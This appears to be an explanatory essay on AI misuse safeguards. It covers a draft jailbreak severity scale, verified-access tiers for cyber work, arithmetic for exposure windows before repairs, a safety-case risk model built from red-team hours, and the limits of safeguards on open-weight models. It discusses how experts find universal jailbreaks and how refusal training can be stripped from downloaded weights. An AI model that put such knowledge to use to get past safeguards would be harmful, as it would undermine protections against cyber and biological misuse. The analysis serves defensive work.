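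Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, comparing their test results gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a smaller gap on a test of scientific research, 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. These gaps are modest partly because a weaker model usually completes the task when the safeguards are triggered. They are also averages, and the reduction is probably much larger for someone who works on security all day.

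### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute over the Amazon report was partly about how serious a bypass has to be before anyone acts on it. Developers and governments had no common standard for this, so Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

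An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score is for results as good as an expert's, or that speed up experts considerably, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
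- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets 0.

The sum of the four scores determines the initial level, unless capability gain is 0. In that case, Anthropic stops scoring and sets the level to 0, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new isn't dangerous however easy it is to find. Otherwise, adding the scores fits a scale on which each step means several times more harm, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities they represent.

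Assessors can raise the initial level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a severe unknown vulnerability in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other open findings.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. In two of its three hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, which makes the jailbreak serious. In the third, a present-day model finds the same vulnerability, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain and the level are both 0.

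The example also shows that assessors will disagree about whether to judge capability gain by the reported answers or by what the technique makes possible. If other models could do everything in the Amazon report, judging by the answers would give a capability gain of 0, and the other three axes wouldn't count. An assessor who considered what else the same technique might find could give a higher score. The draft has assessors judge how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes the attacker, which could be read either way.

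Another difficulty is that the comparison includes other publicly available AI models, so the same jailbreak will score lower as companies release more capable ones, even if attacks are becoming more common. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because fixing one model achieves little while others offer the same help. It is less suitable for deciding how much danger to accept overall, since each developer can justify its own risks by citing the others' models.

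For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement what the protections would be, but a lower threshold for blocking cybersecurity requests is an obvious candidate. This would temporarily block many legitimate users, which is easier to justify at level 4 than at level 1.

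### Different limits for verified professionals

A security tester and a criminal may send the same request, so neither a new threshold nor a better reading of the text will separate them. Knowing who is asking can help. Suppose that attackers send a certain request 100 times as often as other users. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, the request has about a 1% chance of coming from one. If vetting reduces attackers to one user in a million, the chance falls to about 0.01%. A developer that blocks requests with more than a 0.1% chance of coming from an attacker should block this one from the public and allow it from vetted users.

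Anthropic applied this idea on 6 October 2026 in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Its public models block most cybersecurity work, but qualifying professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who is eligible.

| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
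| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | Security teams, critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | The above, plus authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Company and government testing teams, security testing firms |
| Specialized Access | Tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | A limited group of organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government |

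Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with the public safeguards and with those for two of these levels. It used ten challenges that require planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation, and ran each one five times under each set of safeguards. With the public safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 runs at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

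The 46 blocks under Defense Access aren't necessarily mistakes, because that level doesn't cover simulated attacks. The four completed runs, 8% of the total, are more worrying, because they suggest that someone who got Defense Access under false pretences, or who took over an approved account, could sometimes carry out a whole operation. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

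Vetting therefore needs other protections. The programme requires customers to retain data so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. Even with Red Team Access, the classifiers block actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

Vetting also takes time and favours people with credentials. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, but a review for Red Team Access may take weeks, and individual researchers can't apply for it. A talented newcomer with no record of reported vulnerabilities may not qualify even for Defense Access. Some of the people who complained about Fable's safeguards would still have no way to get access.

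Biologists waited longer. In late August, Anthropic's *expanding support for scientists* confirmed that Fable would continue to block professional biology. It also said that the first participants had joined a life sciences access programme, which Anthropic was developing with the US government. By mid-November, researchers could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through the programme. The wide margin of June therefore left most professional biologists without the strongest model for five months, although the Opus models remained available.

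A developer can also give people the results of a powerful model without giving them unrestricted use of it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into existing defensive tools. Anthropic's own tool, Claude Security, scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. The tool limits what they can ask for, so Anthropic has less need to know who they are.

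OpenAI has also staged access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. It began releasing the model to selected organisations in September 2026, ahead of a wider release to paying users, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to expand access and relax the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. In Anthropic's comparison of models, OpenAI's result on a cyber operations test is for a separate version, GPT-6 Cyber.

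For everyone else, the public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, whereas Anthropic's Fable passes them to a weaker model. A mistaken refusal hurts an innocent user more than a mistaken transfer does, so all else being equal, OpenAI should set its threshold somewhat higher than Anthropic. But a refusal also gives an attacker no help, while a transfer gives whatever help the weaker model's safeguards allow.

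## When a quick repair is enough and when it comes too late

A repair can stop future attacks but can't undo those that have already succeeded. How much this matters depends on how many attacks succeed before the repair and how much harm each one does.

### Counting successes before the repair

For an attack that people keep using, a rough estimate is

successes before repair = attempts per day × success rate × (days to notice + days to repair).

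Suppose that attackers make 20 attempts a day and half of them succeed. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other examples below.)

| Days to notice | Days to repair | Successes before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 90 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 4 | 50 |

Noticing an attack a day sooner helps exactly as much as repairing the classifier a day faster. In this example, noticing takes longer than repairing, so there is more time to save on noticing.

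A stopgap can be nearly as good as a repair. If the developer lowers the threshold as soon as it notices the attack, and this cuts the success rate from 50% to 10%, the four days of repair add only 8 successes. The total is 58, slightly fewer than with a one-day repair and no stopgap.

The formula assumes a steady number of attempts, but attempts may increase as a jailbreak posted online spreads. If attackers make two attempts on the first day and double the number each day, a nine-day window allows 511 successes and a six-day window allows 63. Shortening the window by a third prevents 88% of the harm in this case.

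The formula also leaves out attacks that succeed after the repair. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the best method made unseen variants of an attack about 15 times less likely to succeed. With the same improvement here, 20 attempts a day would still produce two successes every three days. After four and a half months, these would add up to 90, as many as in the nine days before the repair. A developer that releases a narrow repair a few days sooner may therefore allow more successful attacks overall.

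### When one success is enough

Counting successful attacks makes sense for harms that add up. Ninety successful scams do roughly ninety times the harm of one, so a repair that stops them after the first ten prevents most of the harm.

For other harms, a single success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

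1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing that to 1% would require a success rate per attempt a hundred times lower, about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

A faster repair protects only against later attackers. By the time the exposure window opens, the harm from this first success has happened or can no longer be stopped.

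The developer can still react to failed attempts. An attacker with a 0.5% success rate fails an average of 199 times for every success. If the developer bans the account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to about 10%, provided new accounts are hard to get.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting an answer after two attempts against Sol and after eight against Astra. This is an improvement, but it wouldn't be enough on its own against someone who needs only one answer and can keep trying. The calculation is pessimistic, though, because a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse similar ones, and OpenAI adds classifiers in production.

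Most serious misuse falls between these two cases. A fraud campaign needs a steady supply of new messages and replies to victims, so a repair can cut it off at any point. An attacker breaking into a company's network may need the model's help for days or weeks, and a repair halfway through could keep the attacker from finishing.

Information is different because the user can keep it. If a model explains a dangerous procedure, a later repair doesn't remove the explanation from the user's computer. The repair may still help if the project needs many answers. Someone who needs 60 answers and gets three a day will have only 27 if the repair comes after nine days.

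But this person could also ask all 60 questions on the first day, especially if they know that the developer repairs jailbreaks quickly. They still can't ask in advance about problems they haven't run into yet. A repair after a few days is therefore most useful against people who will need help when an experiment fails, and least useful against skilled people who lack one or two specific facts. Protection against harm from these skilled people is needed from the first day, as is protection against any harm that one working piece of attack code could cause.

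### Conditions for rapid response

According to Peng and colleagues, rapid response works only if the developer finds new jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them, then quickly updates its system with a method that stops variants as well. Each failure must also cause little enough harm that the developer has time to fix it.

Developers can do a lot to improve detection, for example by paying people who report jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues think monitoring will work best if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. This is plausible for jailbreaks that people share for fun, but less so for those found by an attacker who has a single goal and good reason to keep quiet. In their benchmark, Peng and colleagues also assume that a later review can recognise harmful answers that the system could not catch while writing them.

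A quick update also depends on how the company works. Peng and colleagues call for clear procedures and for development, testing and release systems that can respond automatically. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* suggests running drills before release, so that the people responsible know they can finish a repair in the planned time.

The developer has much less control over how quickly a successful attack causes harm. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. They suggest that it also matters whether people first use a jailbreak for something mild, such as making the model swear, because the developer may then get an early warning and some examples to train on.

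This warning is probably least reliable for the most dangerous requests. Developers often protect these with additional classifiers that don't screen for swearing, so a jailbreak that makes the model swear may not get past them. An attacker who has found a way past the biology classifier also doesn't need to try it on something mild first.

### From test results to an estimate of risk

A developer also needs a way to judge whether its repairs are quick enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which researchers from AISI helped to write, describes one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In the example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its model adds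 less than a fixed amount to the expected harm.

Experts on the threat list the requests that a novice trying to misuse the model would probably make. Paid attackers then try to get the guarded model to answer them, using anything a real novice could use, including jailbreaks from social media or black markets. They can work through the list in any order, which makes their task easier than a novice's. For each attacker, the developer records how many requests the model has answered after each hour of work.

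Actually banning accounts would make this test slow and its results erratic, so the developer tells the attackers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty instead. The size of the penalty depends on how long it takes to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

The next step turns these hours into risk. Suppose that a novice with an unguarded model makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Let *E*(*r*) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those requests. If *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) and *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) are the chances of success after *t* days with the unguarded and the guarded model, then

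*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

In this model, a novice who gets past the safeguards learns exactly as much as one who never faced them, but takes longer. The safeguards reduce risk only because some people give up. If novices make *a* attempts a year, a successful attempt does damage *D*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to continue, the yearly risk is

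*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* for a world with the guarded model and subtracts *R* for a world without the model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

Suppose that 100 novices start each year and that those who finish the work have a 10% chance of success. An unguarded model shortens the work from 120 days to 30, and the safeguards add 60 days.

| Situation | Days of work | Novices who continue that long | Expected successes a year |
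|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 120 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Unguarded model | 30 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Guarded model | 90 | 5 | 0.5 |

The unguarded model adds 3.8 successes a year, and the guarded one adds 0.3. Whether 0.3 is acceptable depends on how much damage each success does.

The method's weak point is the lack of good data on how many people would attempt misuse or when they would give up. The paper calls its model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It suggests choosing cautious values, but warns that too much caution would lead to false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. The method seems most useful for comparing two safeguards or two repair times, since both estimates then rely on the same uncertain guesses about novices.

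### Renewing the estimate after release

A risk estimate made before release soon becomes outdated, because far more people can look for jailbreaks once the model is available. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its attackers working, some of them for months, and recalculates the risk as they find new methods. If it expects the risk to exceed the limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

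The one-month period is arbitrary, according to the paper, but a simulation can help check whether a given period is short enough. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and a universal jailbreak then suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because people who could now work faster still needed time to finish, so a month would have been soon enough in that case.

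The real delay could be much shorter. The simulation assumes that a universal jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, although a widely shared one might. It also assumes that a novice gains nothing from more than a fixed number of answers a day, which is doubtful for anyone who expects a repair and saves as many answers as possible before it arrives.

The safety case covers only novices, so a developer would need a separate argument for skilled attackers. According to the paper, the method is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to do significant harm, and threats that develop faster than a developer can respond remain an open question. For those threats, the case has to rest on how rarely the safeguards fail in the first place.

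### Hours to break, days to repair

The best public evidence on how long safeguards withstand experts comes from AISI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the times behind the fortyfold difference in effort between two leading systems released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about AISI's tests, compares different kinds of misuse. The Decoder reports a spring 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

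| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time to find a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two leading systems | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two leading systems | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| One model in Davies's talk | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |

The ten-minute attack on the earlier leading system used a publicly known weakness, while the attack on the later system required a new universal jailbreak. Jailbreak times also differ between developers, and Davies says that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes and those from others about five hours.

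These differences seem to depend mainly on how much work developers put into their safeguards. AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in a public attack competition. A more capable model can even be easier to misuse if it understands a language or code that a weaker classifier does not.

The most recent results still show no system that withstands expert attacks. Penligent, a security vendor, reported in its summary of OpenAI's July 2026 safety document for GPT-5.6 that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours.

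Repairs usually take longer than this. Sangfor's SESG needs 16 to 24 hours once someone has noticed a threat, and Anthropic expects it can often respond in 1 to 10 days. Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks, though the repair was only part of the reason.

If attackers need *f* days to find a new jailbreak after each repair and the exposure window lasts *w* days, some jailbreak works for a share

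*w* / (*f* + *w*)

of the time. With one day to find a jailbreak and a five-day window, this is 83%. To bring it down to 20%, the developer would have to make attackers search for 20 days or shorten the window to six hours. Six hours is less than SESG's repair time alone, so greater robustness seems the more realistic way to get there.

Using AISI's hours directly would make this calculation far too pessimistic, because most attackers don't have AISI's advantages. OpenAI gave its testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with certain protections removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections during testing so the testers could examine others separately. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

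AISI's hours could also make safeguards look too strong. They measure the work of a small team, while thousands of people may be attacking a popular model at once, and only one of them has to publish a working method. A jailbreak that takes an outsider 500 hours to find could appear within a day if 100 people each spend five hours on different ideas.

AISI also measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, but warns that compliance may not indicate the risk, because the measure doesn't capture whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. Finding a jailbreak in seven hours therefore doesn't mean that someone could build a weapon in that time.

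The most useful figure would be how long the same experts need to break a safeguard again after a repair. A quick repair achieves little if they can find another jailbreak in ten minutes. The GPT-5.5 test could have provided this figure, since OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI reported its jailbreak, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

### Safeguards on open weights

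All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can't change the downloaded copies.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave out the classifiers. Refusal training is harder to avoid because it changes the weights themselves, but AISI says basic techniques can remove it cheaply. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

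A repair doesn't solve the problem once people have downloaded the model. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one. They can also share it if the developer takes down the original download, so the number of days to repair in the exposure window formula is infinite.

A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can still put classifiers around it and update them. That stops people who rely on the service, but not those who can run the model on their own hardware.

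Open-weight models therefore have to be protected before release. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact. But the protection didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can do.

Open-weight models also limit how long a hosted classifier remains useful. Once a freely available model can give the same help, an attacker no longer has to get past the classifier. In 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

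If this continues, a hosted classifier can keep most attackers from getting a new cybersecurity ability for perhaps half a year. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer because others can use it to prepare. For example, a software company can use a model's new skills to find and fix its own vulnerabilities before attackers have the same skills.

A ten-day exposure window would take up only about 5% to 8% of a buffer of four to seven months. That is probably a tolerable loss for fraud or routine hacking. It is much worse for information an attacker needs to obtain only once, because a single day of exposure could end the buffer for everyone who uses that information.

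The length of the buffer also depends on the kind of harm. AISI's comparison covers cybersecurity, and open-weight models may be further behind or closer in biology. Half a year is long enough to fix many software vulnerabilities, but developing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer. Hosted classifiers would therefore have to block biological misuse for longer to be equally useful, but the developer can't control when a comparable open-weight model appears.
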